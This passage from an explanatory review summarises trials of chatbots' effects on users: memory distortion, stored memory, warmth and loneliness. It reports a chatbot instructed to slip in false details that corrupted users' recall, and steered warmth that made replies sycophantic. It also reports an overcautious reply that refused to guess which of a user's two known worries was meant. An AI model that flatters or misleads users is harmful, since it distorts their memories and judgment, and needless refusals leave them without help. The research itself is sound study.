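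Susceptibility did not clearly vary with age, gender or education, which the researchers had named in advance as possible influences. People with less experience of chatbots accepted more false details, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. These two findings are difficult to reconcile and came from a model with many other variables, so they are best not relied on until another study replicates them.

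Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, asked whether discussing false information does more harm than reading it. They gave 180 people an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. The participants were in five groups of 36. After reading the article, one group did nothing further, two read an honest or a misleading AI summary, and two discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, mixed false points with true ones. Its users falsely recalled more points than any other group and correctly recalled fewer.

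According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. Discussion therefore does seem to be worse than reading, though it might also take longer and repeat the false points more often. The researchers tested only immediate recall of articles that had no personal meaning for the participants.

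*Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) found that AI-edited images and videos can also implant false memories, and chatbots now offer pictures of their users' lives, as ChatGPT did for Blashki. By contrast, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) built a chatbot that asked witnesses a brief, systematic set of questions soon after a mock crime. It improved their memory in a later interview with a person. Talking to a chatbot about an event can evidently strengthen a memory if the chatbot asks for details, or corrupt it if the chatbot supplies them.

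### From a robbery video to a childhood

Both MIT experiments planted the misinformation on purpose. An ordinary chatbot has no list of five falsehoods to confirm, and it may invent a detail in one conversation and never mention it again. The experiments show how much a chatbot can distort memory when instructed to, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, the generative police chatbot responded to false details much as a sycophantic chatbot would.

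Participants were also recalling a video or an article, not their own lives. It is hard to predict whether people would be more or less suggestible about their own past. Childhood memories are older and patchier than memories of a video seen within the past hour, which leaves more room for suggestion. But people know a good deal about their own childhoods, and many have relatives who can correct false details.

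Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies of implanted childhood events, with 423 participants, in which about 30% formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46% when researchers included information about the participant's own life in the suggestion, asked the participant to imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it. A chatbot with saved memory has such personal information, and a vivid sentence can lead the user to picture the scene. But the chatbot usually cannot claim that a relative vouched for the story, and critics of the mall study would consider these rates too high. Researchers could run a chatbot version of that study if relatives first confirmed which events had never happened and the invented event were as harmless as getting lost.

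Without such a study, the evidence about childhood memories is anecdotal. Miles Klee reported one anecdote in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025 (*People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*). A woman told Klee that her former partner credited AI with helping him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him as a toddler, and that he also believed he was, statistically speaking, the luckiest man on Earth.

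The story is evidence that somebody can come to see a chatbot as a way to recover lost memories. It is second-hand, and the article printed no chat log. A log might show whether he or the chatbot first mentioned a babysitter, and whether the chatbot encouraged him to search for a trauma, but it could not show whether anyone tried to drown him. Adults seldom remember anything from before the age of about three, which is a reason to doubt the memory but not to conclude that nothing happened. It is also impossible to tell from the article whether AI use caused his other beliefs or whether he turned to AI because he was already becoming unwell.

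Laboratory rates of false memory also can't show whether a particular person's memory of abuse is true. Szojka and colleagues object strongly to using the mall study against people who report childhood sexual abuse, because getting lost is an ordinary event that is easy to imagine and because real victims often deny abuse at first. A person who recalls abuse during a conversation with a chatbot may be remembering something true. The chatbot's involvement is a reason to look for independent evidence and to preserve the conversation.

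### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations. Some users later told Dupré, for *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, that the chatbot had suddenly felt like a close friend who really knew them. Two men whose wives had come to believe in spiritual worlds inside ChatGPT compared their experiences and found that both marriages had started to deteriorate after the update. But, as Dupré points out, OpenAI released an exceptionally flattering version of the model later that month, so the effects of memory and flattery can't be separated by timing alone. Separating them requires an experiment in which only some people get the memory feature.

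*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment run at Google DeepMind. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking with a language model about an assigned relationship topic, such as boundaries or how they show affection. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first day, 992 finished the study and were included in the analysis. Participants were randomly assigned to groups that differed in what information the model received about them. In the control group, it received nothing from earlier days. In the memory group, it received a growing summary of the previous conversations. In the survey group, it received a fixed profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the participant's life, habits and personality, which everyone had filled in beforehand.

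The researchers preregistered their main questions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. This matters in a study with so many measurements because some differences will look impressive by chance. They corrected the preregistered results for the number of tests, but not the exploratory ones.

Closeness, the first preregistered outcome, rose in all three groups, by about 0.15 points a day in the control group, and neither kind of personalisation made it rise faster. Over the five days it averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.28 points for the effect of memory. The upper end is about as much closeness as two more days of talking to the chatbot would add, and memory may have added none. Participants did notice the personalisation, since both personalised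 groups rated their chatbot considerably higher than the control group did on how well it knew them (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey).

In several other preregistered comparisons, the personalised groups did not clearly differ from the control group in how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI, how intimate they said their conversations were, how much they regretted sharing information, or how comfortable they felt asking a chatbot for advice.

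The only clear preregistered difference was in how comfortable participants felt asking people for advice. This comfort fell over the five days in the control and memory groups. It held up better in the survey group, though the difference was clear only for advice from experts and marginal for advice from friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that continues yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so competes with friends. They did not test this explanation, and the control group's result counts against it, because comfort also fell there even though the chatbot remembered nothing.

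The result is also less solid than its preregistration suggests. The researchers had planned a separate analysis for each kind of adviser but combined them into one model instead. Their figure of 0.30 points for experts is the difference in comfort between the survey and control groups for experts, minus the same difference for chatbots. The survey group was 0.07 points less comfortable with chatbots than the control group, so it was about 0.23 points more comfortable with experts. No group went without AI, so the fall in comfort elsewhere might have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

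In an exploratory analysis, the researchers counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages, such as feelings, opinions and experiences. The count rose by about 0.16 a day in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, yet the memory group did not describe its conversations as any more intimate. The difference in the overall average, 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the finding holds up, memory would create a feedback loop, because people would disclose more and the software would then have more to store.

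In other exploratory results, the memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a creativity task, but by the end its members were less inclined than the control group to agree that it is appropriate for people to seek advice or care from chatbots.

After the first day, the memory group was already less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35), although the chatbot had no earlier conversation to remember. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the memory group's model already had instructions on how to personalise, which the control group's model lacked, so later differences between the groups might come from the instructions as well as the memories. They also suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport, but this cannot explain the first-day gap, because the chatbot had no information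 about them yet.

The trial also removed much of what makes a reply like the window sentence worrying. In a two-day pilot, the model escalated the emotion of some conversations, so the researchers changed its instructions in every group to prevent this. They also told it not to speculate about participants beyond the information provided. The trial therefore tested memory in a restrained chatbot, on set topics, for less than a week. It is good evidence that a record of past conversations does not by itself create a rapid bond. A chatbot that combines such a record with declarations of affection, or with guesses about childhood, might have a different effect. A longer UK trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, which imitate building a bond, also varied memory. It found that memory had no effect on social or emotional health, though people with the memory version were more likely to see the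 AI as a friend than as a tool.

### When a chatbot should bring up a memory

A chatbot's memory of a user can be accurate and still unwelcome. Dupré retells the case of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer who mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. For weeks afterwards, the chatbot steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage.

For *Before Bringing It Up*, published in October 2026, Guo, He and Quan interviewed users of AI companions about such moments. Their eight themes come from a round of interviews with eight people, which is enough to identify kinds of problem but not to estimate how common they are. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another user wanted an iced drink, and the companion reminded them of an old preference for avoiding cold ones. A third found that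 the companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. In Dupré's report, the philosopher Lucy Osler similarly warns that personalisation can confirm the stories people tell about themselves and "box you in".

The same interviewees disliked being forgotten. They valued memories that continued something they had shared with the companion, and one praised the companion for asking whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. Few wanted the companion to announce that it remembered. One wanted it to ask before using a memory, while others mainly wanted to be able to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored.

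A larger set of experiments supports the distinction between welcome and unwelcome memories, though it concerns shopping rather than friendship. Huang, Huang and Guo (2026), in *Remembering or monitoring?*, recruited 2,140 people, mostly students, through a Chinese college for six experiments with a shopping assistant. When participants asked for a product, usually a jacket, the assistant recommended the same options to everyone but varied one sentence. In that sentence, the assistant claimed to remember something relevant, such as a budget, or something intrusive, such as late-night browsing or signs of stress, or it mentioned no memory.

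On a seven-point scale, trust in the first experiment averaged 4.86 with the relevant memory, 4.47 with none and 4.35 with the intrusive one. In the second, the averages were 4.49, 4.17 and 3.59. Trust was clearly higher with the relevant memory than with the intrusive one in both experiments. Compared with no memory, the relevant memory clearly raised trust only in the first experiment, and the intrusive memory clearly lowered it only in the second. The relevant and intrusive sentences differed in sensitivity, usefulness and fit with the conversation, so the experiments cannot show which of these differences mattered. In another experiment, a panel that let people inspect, edit and delete memories raised trust overall but did not clearly reduce the loss of trust caused by an intrusive memory.

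All of these memories were fictitious, because the participants had never used the assistant before. In the first experiment, the assistant seemed more trustworthy when it falsely claimed to remember a customer. Huang and colleagues did not ask whether anyone was suspicious, and some participants may have taken the remembered budget as part of a role they were playing. With that reservation, the result suggests that a chatbot can gain trust from a memory-like reply without having remembered anything.

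Guo and colleagues used their interviews to write a set of instructions for chatbots, called Reconsider. Before using a stored item, the model must check whether the item is still valid and concerns the right person, whether the user permits this use, whether it would improve the reply, whether now is the right moment, and how much can be inferred from it. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. The last check forbids extrapolating places, habits or motives from what the user has disclosed, so it would rule out the window sentence if the record holds only the father's death.

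To test the instructions, Guo and colleagues wrote 80 short scenarios and had five current models answer each one with and without Reconsider. Two other language models judged the 400 pairs of replies without being told which reply used Reconsider. Both picked the Reconsider reply more often, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini and uncertain for GPT and Claude. Much of it may have come from the instructions' general advice on good conversation. In a smaller test with two models, the full instructions beat a version that kept this advice but dropped the rules about memory by only 6 and 8 points. The judges often disagreed, and no users rated the replies, so it is still unknown whether people would prefer the ones written with Reconsider.

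A chatbot can also be too restrained. In one scenario, the user had two known worries, a delayed project and a lease renewal, and wrote that "that thing" was keeping them awake. With Reconsider, one model replied that it could not guess which thing they meant. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply, which named the two worries and asked which one the user meant. A chatbot could similarly ask the man who keeps putting off leaving his job whether the delay has anything to do with losing his father.

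## Trials over several weeks of warm and agreeing chatbots

Google DeepMind's researchers told their chatbot not to escalate the emotion of a conversation, so they tested memory without much warmth. Other researchers have made chatbots warmer or more agreeable and followed their users for two to four weeks. Participants mostly preferred these versions to plainer ones, at least at first. There is little sign that warmth or agreement left them happier or less lonely by the end, but some sign that it changed what they wanted from chatbots and how they felt about other people.

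### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, counted humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user as *relationship-seeking* behaviour. Developers can prompt a chatbot to behave this way, but a user can override the instruction, for example by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. It is also hard to write five instructions that increase warmth in equal steps.

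Kirk and colleagues therefore used a *steering vector*. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers and transforms that list in a series of layers. The researchers trained another list, v, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding v at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more probable, and subtracting it makes them less probable. If h is the model's own list of numbers, the altered list is

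h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ controls the chatbot's warmth. The trial used five values, from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (very warm), and at 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaved as usual. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how warm and personal the chatbot seemed rose linearly with λ, and its replies lost little coherence.

Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer chatbots presumably also agreed with users more, so its results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

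The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (their emotional lives or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the end of the trial. Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

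### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* an experience, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally go together, but a gambler may keep playing a machine they stopped enjoying long ago. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a warm chatbot could separate liking from wanting in a milder way.

Participants rated how much they liked the chatbot after every conversation. In the first session, they rated the warm chatbots (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (negative λ) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because participants found the warm chatbots slightly less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than they had at first. Averaged over the month, they rated the warm chatbots about 5 points more likeable but no more helpful.

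Raters usually judge single replies, so a company that trains on their ratings will overestimate how engaging people find a warm chatbot after a month.

Appeal and most signs of attachment peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and fell at the highest level, perhaps because participants found very emotional replies or claims of lived experience off-putting in a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model had a λ of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the highest level. However, the scores came from another language model's ratings of single replies, so they may not describe long conversations.

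The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots. It rose by about 2 points a week at every level of warmth, and slightly faster at higher levels. Meanwhile, participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also slightly faster with more warmth.

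Liking fell while separation distress rose, as the researchers had suspected. But most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot for good. People may feel sad at the end of any daily routine, and the weekly averages don't show a steadily growing attachment.

Participants were also paid to use the chatbot on a schedule, so how often they opened it could not measure wanting. Kirk and colleagues instead told them at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% chose it. People with warm chatbots were not clearly more likely to do so than people with cold ones, because goodbyes were also common at the coldest dose. At that dose, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse for it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses, apparently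 because the chatbot responded coldly.

Warm chatbots raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100, and emotional topics raised it by 7.5. A single session had no clear effect on that likelihood a month later. If people act on such intentions, a month with a warm chatbot could create demand for more of them, but the trial ended too early to show whether this happens.

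### One extra case for every 23 people

Because averages can hide differences between people, Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

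To express how much warmth added to this pattern, they borrowed a measure from medicine. The *number needed to harm* is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, the answer was 23. The published result is an odds ratio of 1.28, meaning that warmth multiplied the odds of the pattern by 1.28. Converting this to a number of people requires a base rate. Suppose that 21% of the people with cold chatbots showed the pattern, which fits the 23.0% in the whole sample. Then:

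- odds with a cold chatbot: 0.21 / 0.79 ≈ 0.266
- odds with a warm chatbot: 0.266 × 1.28 ≈ 0.340
- risk with a warm chatbot: 0.340 / 1.340 ≈ 0.254, or 25.4%
- number needed to harm: 1 / (0.254 − 0.21) ≈ 23

About five of every 23 people would show the pattern with a cold chatbot, and about six with a warm one. For people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, the odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11, which implies that the share showing the pattern rose from roughly 18% to 27%.

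The figure of 23 is uncertain because its one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a conventional 95% confidence interval that only just reaches zero. The true effect could be anywhere from no extra cases to one in about 11 people.

"Dependency" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. A participant qualified if their liking trended down and their sadness trended up, however slightly. Sadness rose in the sample as a whole. Participants did not have to be distressed without the chatbot or neglect friends because of it, as emotional dependence would require. The number needed to harm is therefore a useful measure of how warmth shifts motivation, but it does not mean that one person in 23 became addicted.

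### Warmth that passes for memory

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the AI had seemed to remember their previous conversations. The average was 83.6 among people whose chatbot had a memory and 33.0 among those whose chatbot started afresh each time. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. This effect of warmth alone was roughly a quarter of the increase of about 51 points from memory.

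The warm chatbots may have used memory-like phrases, such as a greeting suited to an old friend. Or participants may have unconsciously inferred that anyone so friendly must know them. Either way, feeling remembered doesn't reliably tell a user whether a chatbot holds a record. The man in the invented case would be more likely to think he had once told the chatbot about the window if the rest of the reply was affectionate.

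Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion could explain why real memory made so little difference in their trial. Memory made the chatbot seem only about 3 points more like a friend, and it did not change how much people liked it. A warm chatbot may already make people feel known, so a record adds little. This explanation is incomplete, because memory did not speed up closeness in the DeepMind trial either, even though that chatbot was restrained.

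Warmth also changed beliefs about AI. After a month with a warm chatbot, people's ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem were about 11 points higher, and their ratings of whether AI is conscious and has feelings were about 5 points higher, though most still believed it is not. A single session had no clear effect on beliefs about whether AI is conscious and has feelings. Participants drew conclusions about AI systems in general after the researchers changed a multiplier in one model, which gave them no new evidence about AI consciousness.

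### Does a month of warmth help?

Participants in the UK trial completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Users of warm chatbots differed from users of cold ones by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small benefits or harms from adding warmth, at least for the general public over a month.

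People felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but the difference shrank as the weeks went on.

Surprisingly, people who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only a single session, the emotional group was no different and the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues infer that talking to a chatbot about feelings does no direct damage but takes up time that people could have spent on something better. This inference relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which was not randomised. It also relies on the policy group's gain of 0.09 standard deviations, for which the paper gives a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25. An interval should normally be centred on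 its estimate, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

An earlier collaboration between MIT and OpenAI tested other features that might make a chatbot feel more human. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Participants typed to the chatbot, spoke to a version with a neutral voice or spoke to one with a more engaging voice. Within each mode, the researchers assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. In the latest version of the paper, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

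With roughly 330 people in each mode, the trial could easily have missed a difference of around 0.15 standard deviations between two modes. It also could not show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one, because all nine groups used one.

More attention has gone to the finding that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Fang and colleagues assigned the mode and the topic, but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made participants lonelier, or lonelier participants may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not fully solve this problem, because their circumstances can change during the trial. A participant whose partner leaves in the second week will probably talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier at the end, even if the chatbot has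 no effect on loneliness.

Some evidence supports this reverse explanation. Hedrih (2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and chatbot use seemed to make loneliness worse. That study had no random assignment either. If both effects are real, the correlation that Fang and colleagues found partly reflects lonely people turning to chatbots, so it likely exaggerates the harm.

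### A chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and her colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a human stranger in a trial published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups. For two weeks, one group chatted every day with Sam, a chatbot that listened, validated feelings and checked in like a caring friend. Another texted a first-year student they did not know. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

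Only the students who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot Sam was no better for loneliness than writing in a journal, although students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that the students needed to give support as well as receive it. With a chatbot, she said, "you never have the chance to give something back". Students did respond in kind more often to a person than to Sam, but the researchers did not vary how much support a student could give. A simpler explanation is that another first-year student at the same university might become a friend. That prospect, which no improvement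 to Sam's replies could provide, may have been part of what reduced loneliness.

If the groups were of equal size, each had about 99 people, which is too few to rule out a small benefit of Sam over the journal. The researchers also warn that new students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as elderly people living alone. For students who have classmates to message, the trial is fair evidence that messaging one of them every day is a better use of time than messaging Sam.

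In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The result was similar, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who most wanted social connection were more likely to see human qualities in the chatbot, so the average may hide effects on the people most drawn to it.

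Some earlier experiments were more encouraging. Knowledge at Wharton describes one in which 15 minutes with an empathetic, upbeat chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Daily conversations for a week also reduced loneliness. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because someone can sincerely report feeling less lonely right after a pleasant conversation and still report on a general questionnaire a week later that they lack companionship. Li's students likewise felt better after talking to Sam without becoming less lonely.

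### When friends seem like harder work

A chatbot might change how a person feels about other people without changing the person's own mood. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Their sycophantic chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, supported the user's views and reasoning, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. Because the model tends to validate users even when it isn't told to, the researchers added a second step to remove any affirming language from its neutral replies.

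Three short studies came first. In one, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical information about equally from both. When 391 other people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots, the sycophantic version gave more emotional support and recognition of strengths than the neutral one (d = 0.54 and 0.73), the same kinds of support the first group had mainly wanted from someone close. It was no more informative.

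Another 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative of their choice. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). However, the study asked only about an imagined conversation, and people may feel they have talked enough because the chat was useful.

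The three-week study provides better evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The suggested topics all involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm. None of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations.

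People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller (d = 0.19).

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop in satisfaction to people comparing their friends with the chatbot. A friend who interrupts or misunderstands may seem worse next to a chatbot that does neither. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on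 participants' own ratings of both the chatbot and their friends. The study also randomized which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so some other effect of the chatbot could have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

The researchers tested one rival explanation, that people who are told they are right in a quarrel might think worse of the other person, which might harm their social lives. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

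There are other reasons for some caution about the satisfaction result. Ibrahim and colleagues listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. The sycophantic chatbot did not clearly differ from the neutral one on three of those four outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and overrating oneself). The researchers also collected satisfaction ratings along the way, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The difference of 0.19 points therefore shows that the two chatbots had different effects, but not whether the sycophantic one lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

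In the last study, 500 people exchanged three messages with each unlabeled version and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, well above the one third expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering users a choice of styles will not protect them from sycophancy. But three messages give only a first impression, and the UK trial suggests that some of the initial appeal would wear off.

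### Where the trials disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, and that this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. In the UK trial, people felt less understood over time, and the decline was faster with warmer chatbots. Both trials were large and randomized, so chance is unlikely to explain their opposite results.

Warmth may lose its appeal sooner than agreement because jokes and simulated feelings can become repetitive, whereas agreement with a user's reasons must respond to something the user has just written. The trials also used different models and asked about understanding in different ways, and half of the UK participants were discussing policy. A trial that varied warmth and agreement separately in one model could settle the question. Until then, the finding that warmth loses its appeal does not show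 that agreement does too.

A larger conflict is over whether talking to chatbots makes people lonelier at all. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while everyone else carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365. The group with daily conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

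Much of the conflict disappears when one looks at what each trial compared.

| Trial | People | Length | What the groups did | Main result for loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Used a chatbot by text or voice, on different topics | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 4 weeks | Used warmer or colder chatbots | No clear difference |
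| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Used agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbots, or none | Lower social satisfaction with agreeing than neutral |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Used a chatbot, texted a student or kept a journal | Less loneliness only after texting a student |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Had daily personal chats with AI or carried on as usual | More loneliness with daily chats |

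The first three trials mostly compared one chatbot with another. If half an hour with any chatbot takes half an hour away from friends, every group loses that time and the comparison cannot detect the loss. The same problem limits Ibrahim and colleagues' result on social time, because the people with sycophantic and neutral chatbots had the same number of scheduled conversations. The French trial compared daily chats with ordinary life, so it could detect such a loss.

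An experiment in which people stopped using AI supports this reading. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (β = −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to using AI. More than four fifths of participants had used AI mainly for productivity, so warm replies are unlikely to explain much of the effect. Some participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot.

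Differences in trial size could explain some of the remaining disagreement. A trial with over 12,000 people can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which most of the other trials would have missed. In the UK trial, people who discussed their feelings for a month were no worse off than people who had one session (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.07). A harm much larger than 0.04 is hard to reconcile with this result, though people were not randomly assigned to those two groups. Participants in France and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also knew whether they were using AI, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. This explains a change in reported loneliness better than it explains people eating dinner alone more often.

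### Do effects this small matter?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a small effect on each user can become a serious one when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that satisfaction with one's social life follows a bell curve and that 5% of people fall below the level at which it becomes a real problem. If everyone's satisfaction drops by 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, about 7.4% will be below that level. That is 24,000 more people per million users, even though hardly anyone would notice so small a drop.

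The calculation assumes that the drop is permanent, affects everyone equally and comes entirely from the sycophantic chatbot. None of these assumptions has solid support yet. Three weeks is too short to show whether people adapt, as the UK participants partly did to warmth. There is a little evidence that the drop affects people equally, since the effects on the main outcomes were not clearly concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. Real users also choose their own topics, and many would never spend 12 conversations on unwise decisions, but they can keep using a chatbot for years.

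A small average drop can also come from large losses among a few people. If 95% of people were unaffected and the other 5% each lost 3.8 points on the seven-point scale, the average would again fall by 0.19. That would be a reason to find the people affected and help them, whereas a slight effect on everyone would be a reason to change how all chatbots reply by default.

Trials like these are poorly suited to finding severe but rare harm. Kirk and colleagues gave their 1,996 participants a button for reporting harm, and people used it only for technical problems. By a standard rule of thumb, when no cases occur among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is about one person in 665. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean about 150,000 people harmed. If the true rate were one in 2,000, which would still mean 50,000 people harmed, the trial would have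 had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no cases.

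## Trials that looked for benefit: therapy chatbots, general chatbots and AI journals

Trials of chatbots as treatment have had better results than those trials of warm and agreeable chatbots, which were not meant to treat an illness. People who used a treatment chatbot for a few weeks usually ended up less depressed than people who went without. For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment.

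### Therabot

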